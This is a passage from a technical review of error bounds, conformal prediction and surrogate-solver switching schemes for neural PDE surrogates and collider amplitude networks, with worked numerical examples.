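In their test, γ ranged from about 1.5 to 9.6 over one unit of time, and its integral was 4.65. An initial error could therefore grow by a factor of e^4.65, or about 105. The surrogate's initial error of 0.0023 contributed 0.24 to the bound, and the residual brought the total to 1.02, while the true error was 0.0024.

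For the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with ν = 0.01, the growth rate in the bound is at least 25, so over 0.8 units of time the bound multiplies an initial error by at least e^20, or about 485 million. Small ripples of the right wavelength do grow at this rate, but they stop growing once they are about as large as the solution's normal variation, while the bound keeps rising.

### Bounds that work for any approximate answer

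The ripple with a height of 0.001 made the residual huge because the residual contains the surrogate's second derivative. Fanaskov and colleagues use functional error estimates, a type of bound from numerical analysis that avoids this. For the resting string, let y be any smooth guess at the true slope u′. Integrating by parts gives

‖e′‖² = ∫ (s′ − y) e′ dx − ∫ (f + y′) e dx

Each integral is at most the product of the sizes of its two factors, and ‖e‖ ≤ ‖e′‖/π. Dividing by ‖e′‖ then leaves

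‖u′ − s′‖ ≤ ‖s′ − y‖ + ‖f + y′‖/π

The first term measures how far the surrogate's slope is from the guess y, and the second measures how far y is from satisfying the equation. If y = s′, the first term is zero and the second is the ordinary residual bound. If y = u′, the second term is zero and the bound equals the true error.

Suppose the true displacement is sin(πx) and the surrogate returns 0.9 sin(πx) + 0.001 sin(50πx). The true error in the slope is 0.25. The ordinary residual bound is 5.56, which is 22 times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the sin(50πx) ripple. If y is the surrogate's slope without the ripple, the bound that uses y is 0.33.

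Finding the best y by optimization can take as much work as solving the equation, so Fanaskov and colleagues train a network to supply it. If the integrals are accurate and the surrogate satisfies the boundary conditions, a poor y only makes the bound looser, whereas an error network like the one in Krasnopolsky's climate model can underestimate the error.

They tested two designs on two-dimensional equations for steady diffusion through an uneven material, using Fourier neural operators and five other kinds of network. In the first design, they trained a single network to return both s and y by minimizing the bound itself. Its bounds were almost as tight as those from direct optimization. In the second, one network learned s from solved examples and another learned y. This gave slightly more accurate answers but much looser bounds. They also trained physics-informed networks on the ordinary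 residual and found that the final training loss was sometimes smaller than the true error, so the loss was not a bound.

Each type of equation needs its own formula. Fanaskov and colleagues cite existing ones for electromagnetic fields, viscous flow and materials that deform permanently.

Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, keep the residual but measure it with a dual norm, which gives less weight to fine ripples. For the resting string, the dual norm divides the nth wave by nπ before adding up the sizes. The result is then exactly the size of the error in the slope. For other linear equations the dual norm ‖r‖′ gives limits on both sides:

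c ‖r‖′ ≤ ‖e‖ ≤ C ‖r‖′

Here ‖e‖ is the error in a norm that suits the equation, such as the error in the slope. A large lower limit proves that the surrogate is wrong, while a large upper limit may only mean that the bound is loose.

Computing the dual norm requires solving another equation with the residual as its load. For the resting string this is −e″ = r, which is as hard as the original problem. Ernst and colleagues save time by doing the calculation on simpler shapes, where fast solvers exist. A rectangle around the true domain gives the upper bound, and a simple shape inside the true domain gives the lower bound.

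The rectangle makes the upper limit looser. For a disk inside a square, the limit was about 100 times the true error. Treating the region outside the disk as a much stiffer material brought the limit arbitrarily close to the true error. The same adjustment worked for a square with a notch of varying angle, where the unadjusted limit was about ten times too large.

The auxiliary equation also needs a fine enough grid. On the notched square, the computed bound was up to 20% below a fine-grid reference value with 128 cells per side, and the shortfall disappeared with 1,024.

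For a time-dependent problem on a domain shaped like Arkansas, the reference bound computed on the true shape was about 70 times the error. Ernst and colleagues attribute this gap to the constants in the inequality, so computing the residual more accurately would not tighten the bound.

Computing the upper bound on the error took 0.15 seconds per input for the notched square and 1.8 seconds for Arkansas, on 40 processor cores. Running the network on a GPU took 0.013 and 0.07 seconds, so the bound takes 12 to 25 times as long as the surrogate's answer. Every new input needs its own bound, while the network is trained only once. Ernst and colleagues call the time for the bounds negligible compared with training, which took 15 minutes for the notched square and two hours for Arkansas.

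### Between the sample points

A computer evaluates the residual at a finite set of points, and a residual that is small at all of them may be large in between. Hsiang and colleagues give a similar example for the input of a neural operator. A ripple of 0.1 × (1 − cos(16πx)) is zero at eight evenly spaced points, so a network on that grid receives the same input with or without it. But the ripple's average over the interval is 0.1, and adding it raises the output of the continuous version of their example operator by 0.1 everywhere.

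One way to bound the residual everywhere is to divide the domain into small cells, compute the residual at a point in each, and bound how much it can change across the cell. For example, if the residual is 0.020 at the centre of a cell 0.001 wide, and its slope is never steeper than 5, the residual is at most 0.020 + 5 × 0.0005 = 0.0225 anywhere in the cell.

The slope limits come from following ranges of possible values and derivatives through the network, layer by layer. At a tanh layer, y = σ(z), the chain rule gives

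y″ = σ″(z)(z′)² + σ′(z)z″

so ranges for z, z′ and z″ give a range for y″. At a Fourier layer the output is an integral over the whole domain. The method replaces this with a sum and adds a proven limit on the difference. Since the layer multiplies its input by a known combination of waves, differentiating the output only requires differentiating those waves.

In two dimensions such fine cells would take too much computing, so the method also stores each quantity's slope across a cell. If u_xx rises from left to right and u_yy falls by the same amount, their sum is nearly constant. The method can find this by adding the slopes, which cancel, whereas adding only the ranges of u_xx and u_yy would count both variations.

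Hillebrecht and Unger handle gaps in time similarly, by adding an allowance for the error of their numerical integral. To compute this allowance, the user has to find a bound on the integrand's second derivative. Hsiang and colleagues calculate their bounds from the network's weights but do not yet account for rounding errors.

They trained a Fourier neural operator for each of four equations and certified one input per equation. The table gives root-mean-square sizes. The Helmholtz equation describes vibration at a fixed frequency, like that of the shaken string.

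| Equation | Certified residual | True error | Certified error bound | Bound divided by true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension (the resting string) | 0.055 | 0.0023 | 0.0080 | 3.4 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.85 | 0.0021 | 0.048 | 23 |
| Burgers | 0.27 | 0.0024 | 1.02 | 430 |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | 0.118 | 0.00028 | 5.88 | 21,000 |

These bounds are loose because of the step from residual to error, not because of the residual calculation. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, the certified upper and lower limits on the residual differ by about 0.00001.

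The Helmholtz test is an extreme version of the shaken string. The smallest divisor is 0.02, so the stability constant is 50. Multiplying that by the residual's size, 0.118, gives a bound of about 5.9, which is about 4,000 times the size of the exact solution, 0.0014. The true error is only 0.00028, so the residual's resonant wave can be no larger than 0.02 × 0.00028, or about 0.000006, which is about 1/21,000 of the whole residual. The network was trained on solved examples, which probably explains why its error in the resonant wave, and so the matching part of the residual, was small.

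Even the tightest bound in the table is not very informative. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, it certifies that the error is at most 0.016 at every point, but the exact displacement never exceeds 0.032 and the largest actual error was 0.003.

Certifying the four surrogates took between 29 seconds and 9 minutes per input on a GPU. A classical solver can solve the one-dimensional Poisson equation on the surrogate's 64-point grid in less than a millisecond. The method can therefore check a surrogate on selected inputs, but running it before every use would be pointless.

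The method also needs an input defined at every point and an equation in closed form. Hsiang and colleagues applied part of the method to a weather network with 572.5 million parameters and proved that its temperature forecast for one July afternoon did not exceed 47.24°C anywhere in a rectangle around California. This result bounds the predicted temperature but not the forecast's error.

Even when no useful error bound exists, the residual can still show that a surrogate has failed. In a run of 25 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the certified residual stayed below 10 for eight steps and then rose to about 100,000 by the eleventh. The certified limits on the residual stayed close together throughout, so the rise came from the surrogate and not from the certification method. A simulation could use such a jump as an alarm.

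### Conformal prediction on the residual

Stability constants are unknown or useless for many of the equations people most want surrogates for. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid them by applying conformal prediction to the residual. They run the surrogate on a set of calibration inputs and compute each residual with finite differences, which estimate derivatives from neighbouring grid values. The size of the residual is the conformal score, and the usual quantile step gives a limit q on the score for the chosen coverage. No step needs a solver run, so calibration cases take very little compute.

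The method has a pointwise version, which shows where in a single prediction the surrogate violates the equation unusually strongly, and a whole-field version, which can reject entire predictions. Applications include surrogates for plasma in fusion reactors.

The coverage guarantee applies only to the residual, so the error in the solution can be as large as the equation's stability allows. For the shaken string, the error can be 0.14 even when the residual's size is limited to 0.01.

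A useless surrogate can pass this test. A surrogate for the resting string that returned zero for every load would have residual −f. Calibrating on typical loads would give a wide band that contained the residuals of new cases at exactly the stated rate, yet every answer would be wrong by 100%. The result is even more misleading for Burgers' equation, because u = 0 satisfies it exactly. A surrogate that always returned zero would have zero residual, and its band would have zero width and 100% coverage. Only a separate check against the initial state would reveal the problem.

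The finite differences add their own error. On a coarse grid, even the exact solution has a non-zero calculated residual, so part of the band's width comes from the finite differences rather than from the surrogate's error.

The user can calculate the residual for a new input directly. If C is known, the bound ‖e‖ ≤ C‖r‖ holds for that input with certainty, and replacing ‖r‖ with a conformal limit that holds 90% of the time only weakens it. The conformal limit is mainly useful for judging whether residuals are normal for this surrogate. On inputs like the calibration cases, about 10% of predictions will have residuals above a 90% limit, however accurate the surrogate is. A much larger share suggests distribution shift.

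Without a stability constant, a user needs some solved cases to get bands that cover the solution. They could then use the size of the residual as σ in the ordinary conformal score, which would make λ a high percentile of the ratio of error to residual. For the Helmholtz surrogate, that ratio was 0.0023 on the certified input, compared with a stability constant of 50. If the ratio were similar on other inputs, the bands could be thousands of times narrower than the certified bound. However, they would cover the solution only on average over inputs like the solved ones, and would fail on an input whose residual contained more of the resonant wave.

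## Long simulations that hand steps back to the solver

When the residual jumps, as it did in Hsiang and colleagues' Kuramoto–Sivashinsky run, a program could call the reference solver, let it run for a while, and then return to the surrogate. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in the signal that triggers the call.

### How errors build up

Chakraborty and colleagues bound the error after t steps by E(t) ≤ ε + L · E(t − 1), where ε is the single-step error and L is the factor by which each step magnifies the existing error. The bound grows faster with each step when L is above 1 but levels off when L is below 1, for example at 25ε for L = 0.96.

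Calling the solver makes ε zero, but the solver starts from the surrogate's state, so the old error is still there. Whether it then shrinks depends on the equation. *ANCHOR* works this out for heat spreading around a ring, with a surrogate that predicts how fast the temperature changes. Let e be the uneven part of the temperature error, which is what remains after subtracting the average error around the ring. One surrogate step gives

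e(next) ≤ (1 − λΔt) · e + Δt · δ

where Δt is the time step, δ is the uneven part of the error in the predicted rate, and λ is the speed at which the longest wave on the ring decays. The uneven error levels off at δ/λ or below. The average error does not, because no heat leaves the ring and nothing damps it. A surrogate that always adds slightly too much heat drifts further from the truth at every step.

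During solver steps, δ is zero. On a ring of length 1 with a diffusivity of 0.1 and Δt = 0.01, ten solver steps remove about a third of the uneven part of the error and none of its average.

In a chaotic system, the error that the solver starts with from the surrogate keeps growing while the solver runs. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, trained a Fourier neural operator on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and found that its errors typically grew a few times faster than chaos alone would explain. The network also left far too much energy in the shortest waves. The equation damps those waves strongly, so a few solver steps would remove the excess. Duraisamy describes solver steps as quenching the error, but they can quench only this excess, while the rest of the error keeps growing.

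### Calls on a timetable

The simplest rule for switching back to the solver uses no error estimate. In *Rethinking Materials Simulations*, Oommen, Shukla and colleagues (2023) simulated a thin film growing as vapour settles on a surface. They ran a conventional solver for the first steps, used a neural operator to jump ahead by a set interval, then restarted the solver from there and repeated the cycle. On an eight-core CPU, this was 30% faster than the solver alone, though they had not optimised the split between solver and operator.

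They also tried handing over to the network once and never returning to the solver. Handing over at time 3 of 50 made the simulation 16.5 times faster but gave the largest error. Waiting until time 10 reduced the error, but it then grew at a similar rate. Alternating between the solver and the network lowered the error, its growth rate and its variation between runs.

Duraisamy lists as an open question whether to hand steps back to the solver on a fixed timetable or in response to an error signal. A timetable takes no computing and needs no calibration, so an error signal is worth using only if it leads to better-timed solver steps.

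### A running average of the residual

ANCHOR, which appeared in December 2025 and in a revised version in 2026, uses the residual as its signal. After each surrogate step, the program puts the new state into the governing equation and divides the size of the residual by the size of the solution. It then updates a moving average:

η(t) = a · r(t) + (1 − a) · η(t − 1)

Here r is the normalized residual and a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old values fade. The residual measures only the error that each step adds, so it is averaged over steps to reflect the accumulated error, which the user cares about. When η passes a threshold, the solver takes over for a fixed number of steps, such as ten, and then the surrogate resumes.

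The threshold falls with time as e^(−γt) because the equations tested all lose energy, so their solutions shrink. In a trial on the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, a constant threshold triggered the solver too late in the run and led to larger peak errors.

*ANCHOR* reports running times for two test cases per equation, and the table shows the first of each, in seconds. The Allen–Cahn and Cahn–Hilliard equations describe materials that separate into two phases. The last column compares the error with that of the surrogate alone. It uses the peak error over the run, except for Cahn–Hilliard, where *ANCHOR* does not specify the type of error.

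| Equation | Solver alone | Surrogate alone | ANCHOR | Speed-up over solver | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, two dimensions | 7.86 | 0.14 | 4.84 | 1.6 | about 80% |
| Allen–Cahn | 3.22 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 3.1 | 33% |
| Cahn–Hilliard | 12.4 | 0.38 | 8.87 | 1.4 | nearly 75% |
| Navier–Stokes | 1,488 | 0.90 | 817 | 1.8 | 67% |
| Heat, three dimensions | 2.74 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 2.5 | about 55% |

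On the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, ANCHOR took 0.22 seconds and the solver alone took 0.15. The Navier–Stokes surrogate is more than 1,600 times faster than its solver, but ANCHOR loses almost all of that speedup when it hands steps back to the solver. If all of ANCHOR's time beyond the surrogate's own was spent in the solver, it handed back about 30% of steps for Allen–Cahn, 55% for Navier–Stokes and 68% for Cahn–Hilliard.

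The developers do not state what hardware they used for these timings. The Navier–Stokes solver may also be slower than it needs to be. It takes time steps of 0.0001 on a grid with spacing 1/256, so the fluid would have to move at a speed of nearly 40 to cross one cell per step. Longer steps would narrow the gap. Duraisamy warns that weak baselines and mismatched hardware are common in this field.

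The moving average is not a calibrated estimate of the error, because its size depends on a. If the residual stayed constant for 100 steps, η would reach 64% of it with a = 0.01 but only 10% with a = 0.001, and the developers use values from 0.1 down to 0.001 for different equations. The threshold does not contain a tolerance either. Its starting value is U · e^(−U), where U is the largest value in the initial field. If U is 1 metre per second, the threshold starts at 0.37, but if the same speed is written as 100 centimetres per second, it starts at about 4 × 10⁻⁴² and the simulation would call the solver constantly. The method works because the developers chose a and γ separately for each equation.

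The developers' main evidence for the signal, η, is its correlation with the true error over the course of a run, which was between 0.98 and 1.00 in the examples they show. Two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whatever the connection between them. If the error grew as the square of the elapsed time, elapsed time alone would have a 0.97 correlation with it. These correlations therefore show that η rises as the error does, but not that it can tell a bad run from a good one at the same moment, which a timetable can't do. The developers did not compare ANCHOR with a timetable.

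The type of surrogate mattered. Solver calls reduced the error but did not stop it growing when the network predicted the next state directly, whereas the error stayed bounded when the network predicted the rate of change and left the time-stepping to ordinary code. Like any method based on the residual, ANCHOR can miss a large error that leaves only a small residual, as in the shaken string example.

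### A learned policy

In *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout*, Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a second network that chooses between the surrogate and the solver. Their method, HyPER, does not estimate the surrogate's error. The second network takes the current state and the time, and outputs a probability of calling the solver. Its training reward depends on how low the squared error is over the whole run, compared with a run that makes the same number of solver calls at random moments. A penalty lowers the reward when the share of solver calls differs from a target that the user sets.

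The main test was smoke rising in a fluid, on a 64 × 64 grid for 20 steps, with a target of 30%. HyPER's cumulative squared error was 0.164, compared with 0.312 for a network with the same design as its surrogate but trained on twice as much data. Calling the solver at random steps gave an error of 0.186, so most of the improvement came from using the solver rather than choosing when to call it.

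| Smoke test | Cumulative error, random calls | Cumulative error, HyPER | Runs in which HyPER did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | 0.186 | 0.164 | 57% |
| Strong noise added at steps 2–4 and 15–16 | 2.443 | 1.706 | 73% |
| Fluid escapes through the top at steps 12–16 | 0.865 | 0.527 | 80.5% |

Srikishan and colleagues explain the small advantage in the first row by saying that the error was similar at every step, so it mattered little when the solver ran. The larger advantages come from tests in which the difficult steps were the same in every run. Since the policy receives the time as an input, it could have learned a fixed schedule with extra solver calls around those steps. Comparing it with random calls can't rule this out. A fixed schedule that called the solver at steps 12 to 16 would be a much stronger baseline in the last test.

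In another test, on water seeping through soil over 100 steps, HyPER had 94% less error than the better of two surrogates. The comparison did not include random calls to the solver.

The smoke solver ran on the same graphics card as the networks, which makes timing comparisons fair, but the team do not report the speed-up over the solver alone. With 30% of steps sent to the solver, that speed-up can be at most about 3.3 times. They compare methods by error divided by running time, where lower is better, so a slower method would score better at the same error.

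The policy outputs a probability of calling the solver, so it provides no error estimate to calibrate. The user can control the fraction of steps deferred to the solver but cannot request a particular accuracy. The policy also depends on its training conditions, and the team trained it on 400 new simulations for the open-top test.

### One long step against two short ones

Numerical analysts have long estimated errors by repeating a calculation with a smaller step. Suppose a method's error halves when its step halves. If one long step is wrong by 0.4, two half-steps are wrong by 0.2. The two answers differ by 0.2, which equals the error of the more accurate answer. The estimate has the right size because the method's rate of convergence is known.

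*Hybrid Neural World Models*, from May 2026, applies the comparison to a network f that can predict a state at any time T ahead in one run:

d(x) = ‖ f(x, T) − f( f(x, T/2), T/2 ) ‖

A perfect surrogate would give d = 0, because the true system reaches the same state whether it evolves for time T or for T/2 twice. Computing d requires no governing equation, solved calibration cases or extra networks, but the surrogate must have been trained on both T and T/2.

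If every prediction is within ε of the truth, and the true system magnifies differences by at most a factor of L over T/2, then d is at most (2 + L)ε. A large d therefore shows that the surrogate is wrong, but a small d doesn't show that it is accurate, since a network that returns its input unchanged has d = 0 everywhere. The developers ran into this case when they tried training on d alone. The training loss fell about a millionfold, but the error against the solver did not improve.

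They tested the signal d on waves in an oscillating chemical reaction, gas flow with shocks, and a ball bouncing inside a box. For each system they predicted 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps ahead under familiar conditions and two degrees of unfamiliar ones, giving 54 settings. In each setting they labelled the quarter of trajectories with the largest errors as bad and computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad trajectory has a larger d than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect signal scores 1, and one unrelated to the error scores 0.5. With 25 bad and 75 good trajectories, an AUROC of 0.76 means that d orders 1,425 of the 1,875 pairs correctly.

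The signal did better than chance in 53 of the 54 settings, with a median AUROC of 0.76. The exception was predicting the ball 16 steps ahead under strongly unfamiliar gravity and bounciness, where the AUROC was 0.44. The error there came from miscounting collisions with the walls. One long prediction and two short ones can presumably miss the same bounce and so agree on a wrong position.

Three more training runs of each network gave a similar median, about 0.75, but some individual results changed. The setting that scored below chance was now the ball at 32 steps, at 0.43, while the 16-step setting averaged 0.59. For gas flow under the most unfamiliar conditions, scores fell from between 0.95 and 1.00 to between 0.70 and 0.78.

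On familiar conditions at the three longest horizons, step-doubling averaged 0.82. A network trained to predict the error, like the one Krasnopolsky's team used, averaged 0.78, and an ensemble of three averaged 0.77.

The program switches whole trajectories to the solver. It computes d for a set of validation trajectories and sets the threshold so that a chosen share, by default a quarter, exceeds it. It then sends every new trajectory with d above the threshold to the solver from the start. With the default share, this reduced the average error at 64 steps ahead by 43% to 52%. Sending a random quarter would reduce it by 25% on average, because the solver's answers count as exact. Sending half of the trajectories to the solver reduced the error by 73% to 87% for the chemical waves and the gas, compared with 50% for a random half.

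With a quarter of the steps deferred to the solver, the speed-up was about three. On the same CPU, the surrogate alone was 72 times faster than the solver for chemical waves and 26 times faster for gas flow. The higher figures of 734 and 186 compare a surrogate on a graphics card with a solver on a CPU. For the ball, the solver is so fast that the surrogate is slower when computing a single trajectory on a CPU.

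This procedure needs only a ranking. It also avoids inherited error, because either the solver or the surrogate computes each full trajectory. If the surrogate ran on its own output, both sides of the comparison would start from the same wrong state, and d would measure only the disagreement that the next leap adds.

### A threshold that moves during the run

Proxima, a control system that Zamora, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Proxima*, developed for simulations of atoms, lets the user state an average error and adjusts the threshold to meet it. The surrogate needs some uncertainty measure, such as the disagreement within an ensemble. When the uncertainty is below the threshold, the surrogate supplies the answer. Otherwise the solver does, and the program compares the two answers to get the actual error. It then updates the threshold:

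new threshold = old threshold − α · (measured error − target error)

The program fits α to the uncertainties and errors collected so far, so α converts a difference in error into a difference in uncertainty. If the target error is 0.9, the recent error is 1.4, α is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.30, the new threshold is 0.30 − 0.1 × (1.4 − 0.9) = 0.25.

The uncertainty measure can have any scale, as long as it rises with the error, because the measured errors supply the scale. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to calibration. But the program can measure errors only on steps where the solver runs, and the uncertainty test selects those steps because their uncertainty is high. Proxima can therefore also send a random share of steps to the solver, which gives a fairer sample of the steps the surrogate would otherwise handle.

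According to *AI-coupled HPC Workflows* (2022), Proxima sped up a simulation that samples arrangements of atoms by as much as 5.5 times while staying within its error bounds. The reference solver was Hartree–Fock, a method from quantum chemistry. A fixed threshold, which researchers had found by trial and error, was sometimes faster but controlled the error less reliably.

Tynes, Chard and colleagues (2025), in *Will it blend?*, applied Proxima, previously used for sampling, to molecular dynamics. They simulated 63 silicon atoms for 2,048 steps, using the DFT code CP2K as the reference solver and two neural force fields as the surrogate. DFT ran the first 1,024 steps, which provided training data, and at least a fifth of the remaining steps. The run took 2.18 hours, against 3.41 hours with DFT alone, a speed-up of 1.57. A DFT step took about 4 seconds and a surrogate step about 0.2, so the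 largest speed-up possible with these settings was roughly 1.6. The controller must have used the surrogate for nearly every step where it was allowed.

The median force error was below the target of 0.9 eV/Å, but a few large errors pushed the mean above it. The density of the silicon was within 0.11% of the DFT value.

However, the switching disturbed the simulation. The crystal's volume began to oscillate about every ten steps, which did not happen with DFT alone. In a hotter simulation with one atom missing, neighbouring atoms hopped into the gap 5.06 times per picosecond, compared with 2.68 for DFT. Each switch changes the forces suddenly, while the code that moves the atoms assumes forces vary smoothly.

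Tynes and colleagues solved this by blending the two sets of forces in a weighted average, gradually shifting the weight from one to the other over several steps. The hop rate fell to 2.80, within 5% of the DFT value, and the speed-up was still about 1.5. The controller had met its target error in the unblended runs too, and the wrong hop rate showed up only in the comparison with a full DFT run.

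### When a signal beats a timetable

A signal can save solver steps over a fixed timetable only if errors build up at different rates, between runs or within one. Suppose the error must stay below 0.05, and ten solver steps remove any error that has built up. The surrogate adds 0.001 of error per step in three-quarters of runs, the easy ones, and 0.005 in the rest. A fixed timetable that keeps every run within the limit has to switch to the solver after every ten surrogate steps, so the solver takes half of all steps. With a perfect signal, the easy runs would switch after 50 surrogate steps, and the solver would take 17% of their steps and 25% of steps overall. If the surrogate is very fast, that raises the speed-up from two to four. If all the runs were easy, the solver would take 17% of steps under the timetable too, and the signal would save nothing.

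In HyPER's standard smoke test, where the runs are similar, calling the solver at random did nearly as well as the learned policy. Step-doubling clearly beat random choice on the bouncing balls, shocks and chemical waves, which vary more between trajectories. Neither result compares the method with a fixed schedule that uses the same number of solver steps.

A ranking and a threshold checked on held-out cases are enough to decide which trajectories to send to the solver, if new trajectories resemble the held-out ones. They are not quite enough within a single run, because the threshold changes which states the simulation visits. Krasnopolsky's team dealt with this by choosing their threshold in 50-year simulations instead of on stored data, and the same approach would work for ANCHOR's moving average. The error estimate needs the right magnitude when the user wants to state a tolerance in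 advance or move to a new problem without retuning the threshold.

A tighter threshold does not always help either. *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (2026) describes a surrogate that runs a simulation of individual atoms whenever its predicted variance exceeds a threshold. The atomic simulation is random, so its results vary even for identical inputs. Tightening the threshold made the surrogate more accurate up to a point, but computing time grew nearly as the cube of the number of atomic simulations. Once the threshold fell below the atomic simulation's natural variance, the surrogate's predictions became unreasonable, probably because it was fitting the noise.

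## Collider event generation that trusts the surrogate only where its estimated error is small

Each simulated particle collision is independent of the others, so an error in one does not change the next input, and a program can choose between the surrogate and the solver for each one. The errors matter when physicists add up many collisions to predict a measurement.

### Amplitudes and events

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the quarks and gluons inside colliding protons scatter and produce new particles. In quantum theory, each possible outcome has a complex number called a scattering amplitude, and the square of its size determines how likely the outcome is. Physicists who build surrogates usually call this square the amplitude too, and write it as A(x), where x lists the momenta of all the particles. The same momenta always give the same A(x).

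The calculation slows down as the number of particles grows. *Amplitude Surrogates for Multi-Jet Processes* (Beccatini, Maltoni and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.3 milliseconds per evaluation when a quark and an antiquark produce four gluons and a Z boson, a carrier of the weak force. More precise versions, which include extra quantum effects called loops, can take minutes or hours per evaluation (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, 2026).

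To compare theory with data, physicists generate simulated collisions, called events, in the proportions that the theory predicts. In the usual method, rejection sampling, a program draws random momenta and calculates a weight w, which is the amplitude multiplied by factors for the contents of the protons and for how the program drew the momenta. It keeps the event with probability w/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight. Because amplitudes vary by many orders of magnitude, w is usually a tiny fraction of w_max, so the program discards most events after calculating their amplitudes. If it keeps one in a thousand, generating a million events requires a billion amplitudes, which take 15 days on one processor at 1.3 milliseconds each.

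Physicists could instead keep every event and its weight, but they would then spend most of the detector simulation time on events that contribute little to the result. This simulation is slow and each event has to go through it, as Herrmann, Janßen and colleagues explain in *Accelerating multijet-merged event generation with neural network matrix element surrogates* (2025).

### A network that learns the size of its own error

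The surrogates in these studies have two outputs, a prediction s(x) and an error estimate σ(x). Both come from training on a single formula, the heteroscedastic loss:

L = average of [ e(x)² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x) ], with e(x) = s(x) − A(x)

"Heteroscedastic" means that the spread differs from one input to another. Raising σ shrinks the first term of the loss and increases the second. For a fixed error e, the slope of the loss with respect to σ is −e²/σ³ + 1/σ, which is zero when σ = |e|, so the best σ at a single input is the size of the error there. Where the network cannot tell several inputs apart, the best σ is the root mean square of their errors, so equal numbers of 1% and 7% errors give a σ of 5%. In practice the networks learn the logarithm of A, which makes σ a relative error.

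This loss is the standard one for data with Gaussian noise, where σ measures the noise. Here the training targets are exact apart from negligible numerical error. Beccatini and colleagues explain that σ instead reflects the error from limited data, imperfect training and the limits of the network's design, which is the epistemic and misspecification error.

Experiments in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* support this reading. The test case was two gluons producing two photons and a gluon. The typical σ was 5% of the amplitude with one hidden layer, 0.38% with six layers, and about 0.005% with a design that respects the symmetries of the problem. The training events came from the same set each time, so noise in the data can't explain this drop of nearly a thousandfold. When the team added 5% noise to the training amplitudes, σ settled at 5%.

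### Pulls, shared bias and gaps

If the errors e are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the pulls e/σ follow a Gaussian of width 1. But if σ equals the size of the error at every input, every pull is exactly +1 or −1.

Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, tested several kinds of error estimate on the same photon process, with 1.1 million events. One was the repulsive ensemble, whose members train together with a loss penalty that grows as their predictions get closer to each other. The penalty is meant to spread the members out like samples from the Bayesian distribution of networks given the data. Once the training set exceeded about a tenth of the events, the strength of the repulsion made almost no difference.

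Repulsion also did not correct errors that all members share. Small networks, with one hidden layer of 32 units, overestimated 55% of the test amplitudes, and their overestimates added up to 3.5 times their underestimates. Averaging the ensemble left these figures unchanged, and training ten times longer barely changed them. In larger networks, with three layers of 128 units, the overestimates and underestimates were almost equal. The small networks slightly underestimated the smallest amplitudes and overestimated the largest ones, in places by a factor of about 100.

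Averaging the members' predictions also leaves σ too large. Suppose each member has a shared error of 3 units and an individual error of 4, so that it learns σ = √(9 + 16) = 5. Averaging 16 members reduces the individual part to 1, and the real error falls to √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2, but the average of the members' σ values is still 5. Dividing it by √16 would give 1.25, which is too small because the shared part does not shrink. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* corrects σ by multiplying every value by a fitted constant, 0.27.

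Bahl and colleagues trained an extra network to learn σ for the ensemble's average prediction. The pulls were well calibrated for small ensembles, but with about 100 members or more they began to pile up near +1 and −1. Averaging had removed most of the members' individual errors, so the remaining error was mostly fixed bias, and σ approached the size of that bias, as expected from the loss formula.

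Evidential regression avoids ensembles. A single network returns four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a probability distribution over the possible mean and variance of the answer. The prediction is γ, and the two uncertainties are

σ_syst² = β/(α − 1) and σ_stat² = σ_syst²/ν

The first corresponds to the σ above, and the second is meant to capture limited training data, with ν acting like a number of observations. The training loss depends on only three combinations of the four numbers, so it cannot determine all four. Bahl and colleagues had to add a rule, and the one that worked better was 2α = ν. The split between the two uncertainties therefore depends partly on that rule. The average error was about 0.003%, similar to that of other networks, and the pulls based on σ_syst were well calibrated.

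Differences between the methods appeared when Bahl and colleagues removed all training events with a total mass between 160 and 240 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy and mass). Predictions inside the gap were only slightly worse, because the amplitude changes slowly there. The spread of the repulsive ensemble rose in the gap and returned to normal outside it. The corresponding uncertainty from a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution for each weight, also rose in the gap but stayed high at all other masses too. Both evidential uncertainties were flat across the gap, so they did not reveal the missing data. Bahl and colleagues expect much larger errors in gaps where the amplitude varies quickly, and a flat estimate would be badly wrong there.

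### A threshold on the estimated error

Beccatini and colleagues use σ to choose between the surrogate and the exact amplitude. They studied two processes that each produce a Z boson and four other particles, one starting from a quark and a gluon and the other from a quark and an antiquark.

When one particle has very little energy, or two fly nearly parallel, the amplitude for n particles is known to be close to the amplitude for n − 1 particles multiplied by a simple factor. The surrogate calculates this approximation, and a network corrects it. For the second process, calculating the exact amplitude takes 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for the amplitude with one particle fewer and 0.012 milliseconds for the one with two fewer. The network takes 0.00002 milliseconds.

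The program uses the surrogate if σ/A, calculated with the predicted amplitude, is below a threshold U, and calculates the exact amplitude otherwise. To set U, the team define a tolerance:

τ = (share of events left to the surrogate) × (share of those wrong by more than 3%)

Beccatini and colleagues try different thresholds on test events with known amplitudes and choose the one that gives τ = 0.001, meaning that one event in a thousand in the final sample is wrong by more than 3%. If the errors were Gaussian, their typical size would be about 1%. They consider that acceptable because other errors in these leading-order calculations are larger. Uncertainty about the proton's contents alone contributes about 3%, and the choice of energy scale changes the shape of distributions by at least 10%.

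With d for the deferral fraction, the speed-up is

speed-up = t_exact / (t_surrogate + d · t_exact)

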